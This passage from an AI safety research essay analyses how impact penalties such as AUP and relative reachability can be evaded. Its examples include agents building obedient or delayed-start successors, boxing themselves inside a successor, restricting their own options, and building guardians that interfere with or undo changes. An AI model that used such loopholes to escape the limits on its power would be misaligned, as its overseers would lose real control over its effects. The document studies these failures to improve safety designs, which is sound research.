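This matters for an agent that uses low impact only to break ties. Suppose its primary goal is that some robot presses the blue button, and it doesn't care how soon. Walking there and sending a robot both satisfy the goal, so the agent chooses the plan with the smaller $D$, which is to send the robot. The secondary criterion therefore gives the agent a reason to build a successor, which the primary goal alone did not.

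### Gaining ability and losing it

Armstrong then reverses the penalty so that it applies when the agent becomes less able to press the red button. In this version, the red button is off the long corridor and 15 moves from the agent, so the baseline value is $\gamma^{15}$. The agent has to stay within 15 moves of the button.

The agent can't avoid this penalty just by waiting at its starting point while a robot goes straight to the blue button. The robot only adds to what the agent can do, since the agent itself can still reach the red button.

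To test whether the robot can replace the agent, Armstrong removes the legs from the parts, so the agent has to give the robot its own and can no longer walk to the red button. If the robot is independent and doesn't go there either, $V$ falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero, and the agent incurs a penalty of $\gamma^{15}$, or about 0.860. If the robot does go to the red button, $V$ rises as it approaches. But the button works only once, so $V$ falls to zero once the robot presses it, and the penalties accumulate from then on.

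The agent can avoid the penalty by building a robot that obeys its orders. Even without legs, the agent could order the robot onto the red button, so it still has the ability to have the button pressed. It can instead order the robot to the blue button, and the robot can go past the red one on the way.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) makes a similar prediction about penalties that keep an agent flexible, such as a penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars. It predicts that in an uncertain world with limited resources, such penalties will encourage the agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. Armstrong's example supports this for penalties on lost abilities but suggests the opposite for penalties on gained abilities, because a successor that the agent can redirect makes the agent more powerful.

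A general argument explains the difference. For any auxiliary goal, let $v$ be the value that the agent and the robot will achieve if they continue with their actual plans. Let $V$ be the value if the agent switched to pursuing the goal while the robot followed its program, and let $V_2$ be the value if both of them pursued it together. Having more choices cannot make the best achievable result worse, so

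$$v \le V \le V_2.$$

A penalty on losses stops $V$ from falling far below the baseline. Since $V_2$ is at least as large as $V$, it can't fall far below the baseline either, so the pair keeps the abilities that the penalty protects. A penalty on gains stops $V$ from rising far above the baseline, which also limits $v$. But it doesn't limit $V_2$, so the pair can become much more powerful than the penalty would allow the agent to be on its own. In the teleporter example, $v$ is zero because nobody presses the red button. $V$ hardly changes, but $V_2$ is close to 1 once the robot can teleport.

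AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's abilities, so the agent needs a robot that causes neither. Armstrong compares this with trying to keep the amount of cash in his pocket low without losing the ability to raise it. He could spend the cash and keep a bank card. In the gridworld, if the agent was eight moves from the red button and has given the robot the only pair of legs, the robot must stay close enough to reach the button in eight turns, and must take all eight if the agent orders it there. In the teleporter example, the robot could commit to teleporting the agent to the red button in two turns if the agent ever asked, which it never does, and then take the agent apart.

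*Subagents and impact measures*, the summary of the series, gives Armstrong's verdicts on the three main measures.

| Measure | Could the agent build the robot without a penalty? | Would delegating defeat the penalty, with the inaction baseline? | With the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | no | yes |
| AUP | probably | mostly | yes |

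The first column covers building the robot, not what it does later. Twenty billion questions doesn't prevent the agent from building a powerful robot, but it counts any changes the robot makes to the chosen features. Relative reachability and AUP differ because they penalize different changes, not because one uses states and the other uses goals. A version of relative reachability that also penalized gains would have the same loophole.

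Relative reachability is therefore mostly intact, but only in the sense that an agent that builds a successor must still be able to reach the states it could have reached otherwise. Naiff and Goel agree that successors do not break such measures directly, but they add that gaining power does. A very powerful agent has so many possible actions that it can change the world drastically while keeping all its own options. Since relative reachability does not penalize gains, an agent could build a powerful successor that protects the agent's options and does as it likes with everything else. Naiff and Goel also note that the agent may not need to build anything, because it could persuade a human to do what it wants.

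### Limiting one's own options

Armstrong describes the loophole without mentioning successors. If an impact penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions.

In the first gridworld, suppose the agent can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor itself without ever raising $V$, because it can no longer turn toward the red button on the way. Its path still goes through the squares that the penalty was supposed to keep it out of.

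In a related example, Armstrong gives an agent a choice between an eight-step route that comes within three squares of a red button and a 46-step route that never comes closer than seven. A robot can press the button only by moving south onto it, and the agent can block itself from moving south for a set number of turns. While the block lasts, the fastest way to press the button is to go to the square above it and wait. The agent incurs one penalty for setting the block, because doing so makes it slower to reach the button, but it can then take the short route without further penalties. The block doesn't interfere with the agent's plans, since it never wanted to go south.

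An agent that would give something up to restrict its later choices in this way is time-inconsistent, meaning that its present preferences conflict with its later ones. One commenter pointed out that this could sometimes be useful to designers, because the agent might restrict itself to gaining power in a narrow, specialized way instead of gaining general power. In Armstrong's examples, however, the restriction only rules out things the agent was never going to do.

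An agent can use a successor to restrict its own abilities very precisely. In the most extreme case that Armstrong describes, the agent is shut in a box inside its successor. The successor has promised to obey the agent's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives an order. The agent formally has exactly the abilities that the penalty requires, but the successor is in practice the same agent with fewer restrictions.

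### From the gridworld to the real world

The gridworlds prove that the penalties can fail. In each example, one can check step by step that the agent's plan incurs no penalty, or a smaller one than the alternatives. This refutes any claim that an ability-based penalty always limits what an agent and its successors can do together. The argument about $v$, $V$ and $V_2$ is general, but it shows only that a penalty on gains sets no limit on the pair's power, not that an agent could always build a suitable successor.

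Part of that further claim has a proof under strong assumptions. Suppose the agent can build the successor in a single step, and the successor can see which goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose also that, for each auxiliary goal, the successor could either help the agent do better than the baseline or make it do worse. It could then also choose something in between that leaves the agent's prospects exactly at the baseline. With made-up numbers, if the baseline value is 0.6, full help would give 0.9 and full opposition 0.1, the successor could help with probability 5/8 and oppose the agent otherwise:

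$$\tfrac58 \times 0.9 + \tfrac38 \times 0.1 = 0.6.$$

It can do this separately for each goal, because it only has to respond to the goal that the agent pursues.

Real construction takes many steps, and each can change what the agent is able to do. In the gridworld, the parts lie next to the agent and have no other use. A real agent would use up materials and energy it could have used for its auxiliary goals, and Armstrong notes that the successor would have to compensate for this. The agent might also build the successor in a place that blocks its own path. Armstrong identifies the building process as the part of his argument most open to criticism. He argues that no proof rules out a penalty-free way to build a successor, so a superintelligent agent could probably find one in most situations. This is weaker evidence than the worked examples, and it explains the "probably" in his table.

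Armstrong also lists the constraints a successor would have to satisfy outside the toy examples. They cover the agent's power, the successor's power and their joint power, how the successor may or may not obey the agent, how the auxiliary rewards may change, and what both would do in situations that never arise. He calls these "a lot of constraints", especially if there are many auxiliary goals. He still expects an agent to satisfy them, because he found solutions to some cases himself, and a real agent would have far more possible actions and an intelligent successor to help it.

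He adds that the agent doesn't have to avoid the penalty completely, because almost anything useful it does will incur some penalty. Delegating only has to incur a smaller penalty than the alternatives. If low impact is a secondary criterion, the relevant alternatives are the other plans that meet the primary goal. An agent that could make nine paperclips with very little measured impact would build a successor only if doing so lowered that impact further. If the job requires the agent to become much more capable, the penalty for doing it directly is much larger, so building a successor can incur a larger penalty and still be preferred.

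## Can the penalty be redefined so that delegation no longer helps?

Armstrong's successors get around AUP because the penalty measures the agent's ability to do something it does not value, such as press a red button. The agent can hold that ability at any level without giving up anything it cares about. In 2020 Alex Turner, *Conservative Agency*'s first author, proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own primary goal instead.

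### Turner's revised penalty

Turner begins with an auxiliary goal that gives the agent a score of 1 while it is switched on and 0 otherwise. Hoarding resources, dodging shutdown and taking over the world would all make the agent better at surviving, so a penalty on changes in this ability should cover them. But the agent could build a machine that would limit the agent to its original chance of survival if it ever started optimizing for survival, much as Armstrong's robot does with the red button.

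His fix is to base the penalty on the agent's ability to achieve its primary goal $R$ instead of auxiliary goals. An agent gains power in order to achieve $R$, so it can't gain power that serves this purpose without also increasing the ability that the penalty measures.

He makes three further changes. The penalty ignores the reward the agent collects on the spot, since the aim is to limit power and not reward. It ignores losses of ability, because using up a one-off opportunity is harmless. And it has a new scale. The result is

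$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(E[V_R(s_a)] - E[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$V_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from state $s$ if it pursued $R$ perfectly and ignored the penalty. The state $s_a$ follows action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ follows a turn of doing nothing, so the numerator is the ability the agent gains by acting instead of waiting. $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of waiting one turn and then pursuing $R$ perfectly, so the denominator is the expected reward the agent would lose by waiting that turn. As before, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

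Scaling the penalty matters when a single turn makes little difference, as when the agent could disable an off switch a turn later with almost the same result. The unscaled penalty is then close to zero, and dividing it by the small loss from waiting restores its size. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, because doing nothing is already optimal, Turner has it do nothing.

He tried the equation on the off-switch gridworld. The earlier trial-and-error AUP agent disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less, and the new one did so only at 0.125 or less.

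### Does a successor still help?

The agent maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$, not $R$, so one might worry that it could become much better at the first while its ability at the second stayed low. Turner points out that this is impossible. The penalty only ever subtracts, so any behavior earns at least as much $R$ as $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and

$$V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) \le V_R(s).$$

This step holds, but it only sets an upper limit. A capable agent's $V_R$ is high from the start because it reflects every plan open to the agent, including plans to build a maximizer. The agent can improve at its penalized objective until it reaches that limit, as Turner acknowledges in a footnote.

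Turner then considers a successor that cancels all later penalties. Such a successor would have to keep the agent's ability about the same after any action as after waiting. Turner infers that it would have to destroy the agent's ability to do better at $R$, and he asks why the agent would build it.

Armstrong replied that this is incorrect. The successor has to make the agent's actions equally good, but their shared value can be high. It can cripple the agent so that nothing the agent does makes any difference, then pursue $R$ without restraint. Suppose the reward comes when any robot presses a blue button, and the successor will press it in nine turns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the crippled agent can expect $0.99^9 \approx 0.914$ whatever it does. The numerator of the fraction is therefore zero, and the agent gets its reward, which answers Turner's question about why the agent would build the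 successor.

An agent that is content to do nothing doesn't need to be crippled, because waiting never incurs a penalty. It only has to avoid the penalties for building the successor. Armstrong described a way to do this, which Turner credits to a reader called Ofer. Suppose the robot takes five turns to build and nine more to reach the button. At the outset, the agent programs the robot to hold the agent back and waste a turn if it is finished on schedule, but to start at once if it is finished a turn late. The reward then arrives after 15 turns in both cases. At every stage of building, continuing is worth exactly as much as pausing, so the agent gains no measured ability and incurs no penalty. The one-turn delay lowers the value of the reward from $0.99^{14} \approx 0.869$ to $0.99^{15} \approx 0.860$.

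Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions. He was still hopeful because problems that people said doomed AUP had usually turned out to be fixable design choices. Armstrong replied that people kept proposing impact measures they said would work, and he kept finding ways to break them. These two track records more or less cancel out. The five-turn construction is better evidence, and it works as long as the agent can set the robot's program early and can't change it later.

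### The price of ordinary progress

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea made sense even without successors. He asked how anyone could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner compared the agent to a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah thought this was clear only because the employer had named the forbidden upgrades. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or buy steel that reduces the defect rate.

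A simple case shows the difficulty in the equation. An agent is ten moves from a one-off reward of 1. Each of the first nine moves brings the reward a turn closer than waiting would, and the denominator also measures a turn's delay, so the fraction comes to $1/\gamma$, or about 1. Each of these moves incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$. The tenth incurs none, because once the agent has collected the reward there is no more to gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent goes straight to the reward if $\lambda$ is below about 0.1. Above that level the trip isn't worth the penalty, so the agent stays put.

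Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, had predicted this. She expected the revised penalty either to do nothing or to make the agent useless, depending on $\lambda$. She suggested a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should deliver the strawberry without taking over the world at some value of $\lambda$, rather than switch directly from taking over the world to doing nothing as $\lambda$ increases.

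Delegating can also incur a smaller penalty than working alone. Suppose an agent would need 30 turns to do a job alone, but could build a machine in five turns that would finish it in nine more. If the agent works alone, its first 16 turns incur no penalty, because its work has not yet changed the quickest way to finish, which is to build the machine. The next 13 turns incur a penalty of about $\lambda$ each, and the last incurs none. If the agent builds the machine, it is penalized for five turns and then waits without penalty. An agent that chose the adequate plan with the smallest total penalty would therefore build the machine, even without Armstrong's scheduling trick.

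This conflicts with a condition that Turner sets. He wants catastrophic plans to incur, for example, ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan, so that designers can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. But he notes that the revised term is generally no more than $\lambda$. One step toward enormous power therefore incurs about the same penalty as one step toward a paperclip.

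A commenter found another weakness in the scale. If the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large, so other actions that increase the agent's power receive only a small penalty. An agent might arrange to gain power in a few lightly penalized steps, perhaps giving up distant galaxies for total control of the Milky Way. Turner thought that bounding the reward might prevent this.

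Krakovna's other main objection was that the revised penalty ignores harm that does not help the agent. If an AI earned its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory, the penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not to letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Turner agreed that his equation was unsuitable for ordinary side effects. He was trying to stop a superintelligent agent from seizing power, and he thought this had to come first.

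### When the goal is capped and already met

For the revised penalty, a satisfied agent is a similar case to the virus laboratory. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on every turn that at least nine paperclips exist, and nine are locked in a perfectly safe drawer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its ability $V_R$ is 100, the highest possible value. If it switches on a staple maximizer that leaves the drawer alone, $V_R$ is still 100, so there is no gain to penalize.

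The denominator is also zero here, so Turner's special rule applies and the agent does nothing. This would stop it from switching on the staple maximizer, but the agent can avoid the rule by acting earlier. If it switches on the maximizer one turn before it finishes the ninth paperclip, waiting would still set it back, so the denominator is not zero and the rule does not apply. Using the turn to switch on the maximizer leaves the agent exactly as far from finishing as waiting would, so the penalty is zero. An agent in a hurry would not waste the turn, but an agent that treats all adequate plans as equal has no reason to avoid wasting it, and the tie-break does not give it one.

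Turner's own illustration depends on a goal without a cap. He compares making ten paperclips a day with making ten a day while also controlling a conglomerate that could make millions but never does. If the goal counts every paperclip, controlling the conglomerate makes the agent more able to achieve it, so the penalty can in principle differ between the two plans. But if the goal is ten a day and both plans reliably meet it, the agent is equally able to achieve it under either plan.

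The revised penalty works better against insurance. Suppose the drawer isn't quite safe and the paperclips would survive with probability 0.96, or 0.999 if the agent switched on a powerful guard. One turn of delay adds very little risk, but the equation divides a tiny gain by an equally tiny loss from waiting, so switching on the guard still incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$. If the agent's reward is 1 for keeping the paperclips safe, the guard adds at most 0.039, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 is enough to deter the agent from using it. Used as a tie-break, the penalty would also favor leaving the drawer alone. A guard with a delayed start, like Armstrong's robot, could avoid the penalty.

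Designers could keep the cap on the task and measure ability by the uncapped number of paperclips. Turner's inequality would still hold, since a capped count is never larger than the full count. Building a paperclip maximizer would then raise the agent's measured ability, though again the agent could hide the rise with a delay. A staple maximizer would not raise it, and might lower it by taking the steel. The old auxiliary goals would better detect the missing steel, and Krakovna preferred random goals partly because they cover more of what people might care about. But using those goals would bring back the loophole Turner was trying to close.

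### Changing the comparison with inaction

Other proposals keep the auxiliary goals and change the term for doing nothing. In a comment on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Koen Holtman asked what would happen if designers deleted that term. The penalty would then depend on how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, rather than on how much its action changed that ability, so doing nothing would no longer guarantee a penalty of zero.

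Holtman quickly noticed that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at those goals. Suppose a person is one step from Armstrong's red button and about to press it. The agent can expect the button to be pressed next turn, so its value for that goal is 0.99, compared with 0.923 if it had to walk eight steps itself. Ordinary AUP subtracts the value the agent would have if it did nothing, which is also 0.99, so the person makes no difference to the penalty. Without the subtraction, the agent can lower its penalty by locking the person out. Turner agreed that, with this change, an agent that could see the whole world would stop people from pursuing the goal, but he thought the change was "a pretty decent idea" if the agent could see only part of it.

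Even then, deletion would leave the agent a reason to build a successor. The penalty would be lowest if the agent could achieve nothing, so it would benefit from building a successor that locked it up and stayed away from the red button.

Armstrong's recommendation to use one policy for both the baseline and the rollout is more promising, because the robot in his example is then no longer completely free, though it can still gain power. A reader objected that this matches a fixed inaction baseline only on the first step, since the comparison restarts each turn. Armstrong answered that the agent does nothing once the robot exists, so the later comparisons make no difference.

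Applying a rollout to Turner's equation mostly delays the agent. If the comparison extends nine turns ahead, the agent can set the robot to start on a fixed date roughly nine turns later than before. The result is then the same whether the agent finishes the robot now or after a pause. Naiff and Goel discuss a related compromise, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for a period and compares it with doing nothing throughout. This encourages some useful tidying, such as closing a door after fetching the groceries, but they note that it misses effects that occur after the period ends.

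The same reader suggested treating inaction as if no time passed. Armstrong replied that this would distort goals whose value changes with time and would not stop the agent from building a successor. Another reader proposed a random action as the baseline, so that the agent could not cancel every penalty by waiting. Turner worried that the agent might predict the random action, though designers could average over all possible actions instead. Averaging doesn't help once a successor has made all the agent's actions equivalent, because a random action is then worth the same as any other.

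### Responsibility

Holtman thought the deeper cause of the loophole was that the penalty does not distinguish between humans and successors. In his example, Alice and Bob's son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people have built a complicated system for deciding such cases. Holtman expected that a robust impact measure would also need to use specific facts about its environment.

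Turner called responsibility "a red herring" and said that simple measures already scaled to complex environments. In his view, an agent that gains little power can't cause a catastrophe, so designers don't need to work out which changes in the world it is responsible for. They can measure the agent's abilities and ignore effects such as a tornado that it might set off by walking north.

That argument works only if the agent's measured ability rises with the power it creates, which stops being true when that power belongs to a successor. AUP's good results in SafeLife do not show that it handles this case, because the agents there had no successors. In a later exchange with Holtman, Turner accepted that using impact measures to prevent side effects would eventually require information about what people value, for instance to weigh pigeons against cats, but he still thought that using them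 to prevent dangerous power-seeking would not. Holtman replied that understanding power requires a model with at least two players. He seems to be right about successors, since a measure of one agent's ability leaves out what the agent and its successor could do together.

Assigning responsibility is also hard, because a rule that holds the agent responsible for its successors' choices needs a definition of which objects make choices. Armstrong imagines that the agent sends a boulder rolling past the red button instead of a robot. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, but a robot with a fixed program is no freer to turn than the boulder is.

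Krakovna raised a different problem, which arises if an impact measure excuses effects that are hard to predict, as people generally do when they hold a pedestrian responsible for walking into traffic but not for being hit by a falling brick. The agent would then have a reason to work through unpredictable processes, which could include a successor more intelligent than itself.

### Later work

Turner never presented the equation as finished. At the end of his 2020 series, he gave a 25% chance that a simple formula could prevent catastrophes. He later added a warning to his article that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he had come to see as a misconception about how training works. In a discussion after that, he and another researcher who had worked on impact measures agreed that the measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion.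 Both had moved on. Their reasons for leaving the subject were broader than Armstrong's loophole.

An agent can use successors to get around a penalty based on its own ability, and no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to fix this. Overman and Bayati base the penalty on overseers' scores instead, but for other reasons. They object that AUP requires values that are hard to compute, gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and offers no guarantee about how often things go wrong. Their method raises $\lambda$ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm.

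However, this design still assigns zero penalty to the baseline action. If that action is to do nothing, an agent whose successor is already running can wait without penalty. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it only pushes the agent toward waiting, which it is already doing. The guarantee assumes that enough caution eventually makes the agent's behavior safe, and a harmful successor that keeps running while the agent waits would violate that assumption. The overseers would have to object before the agent switched the successor on.

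Nayebi keeps a form of AUP but relies on a different condition to make successors safe. His proof requires every agent that the first one creates to inherit the same ranked values.

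## What would an agent do once its goal is met?

Armstrong's agents subtract the impact penalty from a reward, and they delegate because they still have reward to collect. By contrast, an agent that ranks low impact second to a capped goal has nothing left to collect once it meets the target. When two plans both reach the target, extra reward cannot make up for extra impact. Armstrong's posts on successors do not cover such an agent, so one has to infer its behavior from his constructions. The impact scores in the examples are invented.

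### The four plans with successors left out

The agent needs at least a 0.95 probability of having nine paperclips. Plan A won easily when the impact measure counted everything a maximizer did. The last column gives the scores under a measure that counts only what the agent does itself.

| Plan | Meets the target? | Impact, successors counted | Impact, successors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make the paperclips and stop | yes | 1 | 1 |
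| B: make the paperclips and leave a maximizer running | yes | 1,000 | 1 |
| C: leave all the work to a maximizer | yes | 1,000 | 0 |
| D: do nothing | no | 0 | 0 |

In plan B, the agent bends the same wire as in plan A and then flips a switch. The measure ignores what happens after the switch is flipped, so B's score falls to 1 and ties with A's. In plan C, the agent does almost nothing except flip the switch, so C's score falls to 0 and it becomes the preferred plan.

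Whether the agent builds a maximizing successor depends on how impact is measured. If the measure counts a successor's effects, as an outcome-based measure with a fixed inaction baseline does, the agent avoids building a maximizer.

If the measure excludes successors and the agent will do the work itself anyway, the agent is indifferent between A and B. If it chose by tossing a coin, it would start a maximizer half the time. Over ten jobs, it would have a 99.9% chance of starting at least one.

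If a successor can take over the work, delegating counts as lower impact than acting, so the agent prefers C. The preference for low impact is then worse than no preference at all. An agent choosing at random among the three adequate plans would pick A a third of the time, but an agent with this preference never picks it. Armstrong's gridworld without the one-way door has the same ordering.

Adding "take as few steps as possible" as a third rule would only break the tie between A and B. The agent would prefer A because B has one more step, but C has fewer steps than either.

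### Before and after the target is met

Suppose the agent already has nine paperclips in a perfectly safe drawer. It can stop, or it can switch on a maximizer that leaves the drawer alone. Under the impact measure that ignores successors, stopping scores 0, and switching on the maximizer also scores 0, or slightly more if the measure counts flipping the switch. No plan can score below 0, so delegation can't score lower than stopping. At worst, the satisfied agent is indifferent, and even a tiny penalty for flipping the switch makes it stop.

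In the comments under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong conceded the main premise of this argument, that building a successor can't have a lower penalty than doing nothing forever. He added that designers usually want the agent to do something and will set the penalty accordingly. That is a good answer for an agent with work left to do, but a satisfied agent has none. A more general argument in the same discussion is that the penalty hinders the agent, so spending a few turns neutralizing it should be worthwhile. This too depends on the penalty keeping the agent from something it still wants.

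The danger is therefore greatest before the agent meets its target. Doing nothing is not yet good enough, so the agent must either make the paperclips itself or delegate the work. If the impact measure doesn't count successors' effects, delegating can score better. Each new order puts a satisfied agent back in this position.

A maximizer built at that stage can also keep running after the job is done, and the satisfied agent may have a reason to leave it on. Suppose the impact measure is outcome-based and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which already includes the running maximizer. Leaving it on then scores 0, while switching it off might score 1,000 because the world would soon look very different without it. An agent that wanted the lowest score would therefore leave it on.

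The scores are reversed if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. Leaving the maximizer on scores 1,000, while switching it off early might bring the score back to about 1. The agent would then clean up after itself, but the same baseline can also lead it to undo results that people wanted.

### The second goal has no cap

So far, the satisfied agent could reach the lowest possible impact score by stopping. Sometimes stopping won't achieve this, and the agent then still has something to pursue, because nobody has set a level at which its impact is low enough.

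The 2011 argument for becoming a maximizer can then apply to the secondary preference. A satisfied agent gains nothing from having more than nine paperclips, but it still prefers any reduction in impact, however small. It would therefore prefer to build a successor if the successor could lower the measured impact by more than its construction raised it. This successor would maximize low impact rather than paperclips. "Guardian" is a convenient name for a successor that keeps running to hold the measured impact down.

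Ordinary capped goals have a similar problem when an agent keeps guarding and recounting its paperclips to become surer of success. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. They note that some goals avoid it because the agent can reach a point where nothing it does could improve its chances. Making exactly a thousand paperclips may be such a goal, because extra paperclips would spoil the result.

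For the paperclip goal, a required probability of 0.95 prevents entrenchment. For the impact goal, the agent would stop at zero impact, and the choice of baseline determines whether it can get there by doing nothing.

### Interference

Interference means preventing changes that the agent did not cause, as the starting-state baseline encourages an agent to do.

The sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues is unusually relevant to a tie-break because the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. An agent with no impact penalty left the dish alone most of the time. With a penalty that used a starting-state baseline, the agent chose the wrong route and took the dish off.

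A satisfied agent with this baseline would have to deal with much more than one dish, because people age, move house and put up buildings. Suppose these changes add 1 to the measured impact each year, and a guardian would add 20 when built but slow the increase to 0.1 a year. After a century, the measured impact is 100 if the agent does nothing and 20 + 10 = 30 if it builds the guardian. Building the guardian results in a lower measured impact than doing nothing after about 22 years.

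The agent could try to protect its achieved goal on its own, but people might switch it off or give it other work. A separate guardian would keep going if that happened. The guardian would also have to last, since the world keeps changing.

One measure in the sushi experiment did not cause interference. It checked only whether the agent could return to the starting state, which was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Arbital warns about this kind of failure in chaotic systems such as the weather, where any act may count as the largest possible impact. An agent whose measure had reached its maximum would have no reason to build a guardian, but also none to avoid building a paperclip maximizer.

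### Offsetting

Offsetting means undoing the agent's own effects to return to the baseline. The inaction baseline encourages offsetting because the nine paperclips would not exist if the agent had never acted.

In the vase experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. For the rest of the 20-step run, only the penalty still mattered, which makes this agent the closest tested equivalent of a satisfied agent. With the inaction baseline and a discounted version of relative reachability, it put the vase back on the belt. It also did this under every version that penalized gains as well as losses. When the penalty covered only permanent losses, the agent left the vase safe. The rescue had incurred no penalty because the agent could always move the vase back.

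Whether a satisfied agent would destroy its own paperclips depends on the wording of the goal. If the goal is to have made nine paperclips, the agent can melt them down afterward. If the goal is for nine to exist next year, the primary goal protects them, though only up to the required probability. Plan A succeeds with a probability of 0.96, and the extra 0.01 is worth nothing to the agent. It could therefore arrange to melt the paperclips with a probability of 1/96, since

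$$0.96 \times \tfrac{95}{96} = 0.95.$$

This would reduce its expected impact and still meet the target.

The agent might also keep the paperclips but undo whatever good they did. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI alters its programmers so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed idle. The effects of a job keep spreading after the agent finishes it, so a guardian could keep finding more of them to undo. Naiff and Goel consider undoing old changes especially harmful because people may have made decisions that depend on them, and a guardian left running for decades would undo old changes constantly.

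Offsetting could even lead an agent to build a dangerous maximizer while its impact measure counts successors correctly. Arbital briefly mentions an AI that introduces random generators of unfriendly AI because its own work has made unfriendly AI less likely. Suppose the agent's task is to fix a security flaw. Without the fix, someone else's maximizer will escape with a probability of 10%, and the fix lowers this to 4%. If the agent now releases a similar maximizer with a probability of 6.25%, the overall probability is

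$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 = 0.10.$$

The flaw is fixed, and the world is as likely to contain a maximizer as it would have been without the agent. An outcome-based measure that compares probabilities, such as "twenty billion questions", would score this as an improvement. Counting successors makes the agent avoid changing the probability that a maximizer exists, which usually, but not always, means not building one.

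Ability-based measures create a further motive, because an agent can lower its penalty by limiting its own abilities. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* shows that this works with both baselines in its title. A satisfied agent near Armstrong's red button could often lower its penalty by walking away. If it had gained an ability that it couldn't easily give up, such as knowledge, it might instead build a jailer to restrain it.

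### A baseline that lets the agent rest

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the motives for interference and offsetting. A satisfied agent that waits has zero impact at every step, so no guardian could improve its score.

The table shows how each baseline affects a satisfied agent with an outcome-based measure.

| Baseline | Measured impact if the agent stops | Reason to build a guardian | Does a maximizer that is already running add to the score? |
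|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | grows as the world changes | to stop the world from changing | yes |
| Inaction from the start | whatever its own work left behind | to undo its own effects | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | zero | none | no |

The stepwise baseline lets the agent do nothing once its goal is met, because it takes the present world as its starting point, including any maximizer already running. Inaction rollouts help only if the agent correctly predicts a successor's effects when switching it on, because the agent has no reason to correct a mistake later.

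### Capping the secondary goal

If the guardian problem comes from an uncapped goal, an obvious response is to cap the goal. Naiff and Goel use an impact tolerance, a level below which they consider impact acceptable. With a tolerance of 5, for example, the agent could treat every plan with a measured impact of 5 or less as equally good.

Under strict minimization, the vast machine that holds the world still beats plan A because its measured impact is only 0.5. With a tolerance of 5, the two plans tie, so the agent has no motive to build the machine but could still build it. Plans B and C remain unacceptable as long as the measure counts successors. This is the original problem with capped goals, on a smaller set of plans. A third goal could break the new ties, but whichever goal is ranked last will either give the agent a reason to keep doing more or leave some plans tied.

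The agent also has to be able to stay within the cap. With a starting-state baseline and a world that changes by 1 each year, an idle agent exceeds a tolerance of 5 after five years. It would then interfere to stay as close to the threshold as it could, so the cap would only have delayed the guardian. The inaction baseline is more promising, because the lasting effects of making nine paperclips might stay below 5 if the measure counted only effects the agent could foresee.

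Uncertainty causes a different problem. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately leave the impact penalty unbounded. Suppose plan A has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident with an impact of a billion. This raises its expected impact from 1 to 1,001. Building a guardian that prevents the accident but has an impact of 500 itself would lower the total to 501. Both totals are far above the tolerance, so the agent would choose the lower one and build the guardian.

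According to Arbital, someone once proposed a penalty in the form of a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. Yudkowsky objected to the denominator. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast impacts.

Designers could deal with this by capping the impact of each possible outcome before averaging. If no outcome can count for more than 1,000, the accident adds only 0.001 to plan A, which is then well within the tolerance. Designers could instead require at least a 95% chance that the impact is at most 5, but a plan with a 4% chance of releasing a maximizer would pass that test. With capped outcomes, the same plan would have an expected impact of at least 40 and would fail.

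Even under the better version, a plan that usually has an impact of 1 can include a 0.4% chance of creating a maximizer before its expected impact reaches 5. If the agent took that much risk on each of a hundred jobs, the chance of at least one maximizer would be about 33%. The agent would have no reason to seek out such plans, but the tie-break would not make it avoid them.

### A final preference for inaction

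Designers could instead make the agent want to be inactive once it has finished. Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by putting barriers in the way of shutdown and removing them when it completes a task. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that designers could define shutdown as using less than a set amount of computing power.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down is much less prone to entrenchment. An agent that has made its paperclips can go on protecting them, but an agent that has shut down can't do anything more, so it would have to take any extra precautions first. It might, for instance, disempower humanity to make sure that nobody interferes with its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block such an attempt, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. This is plausible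 if the off switch is within reach, but less convincing if people are withholding shutdown until the agent finishes a hard task. Several commenters worried that the agent would cause harm so that people would switch it off sooner.

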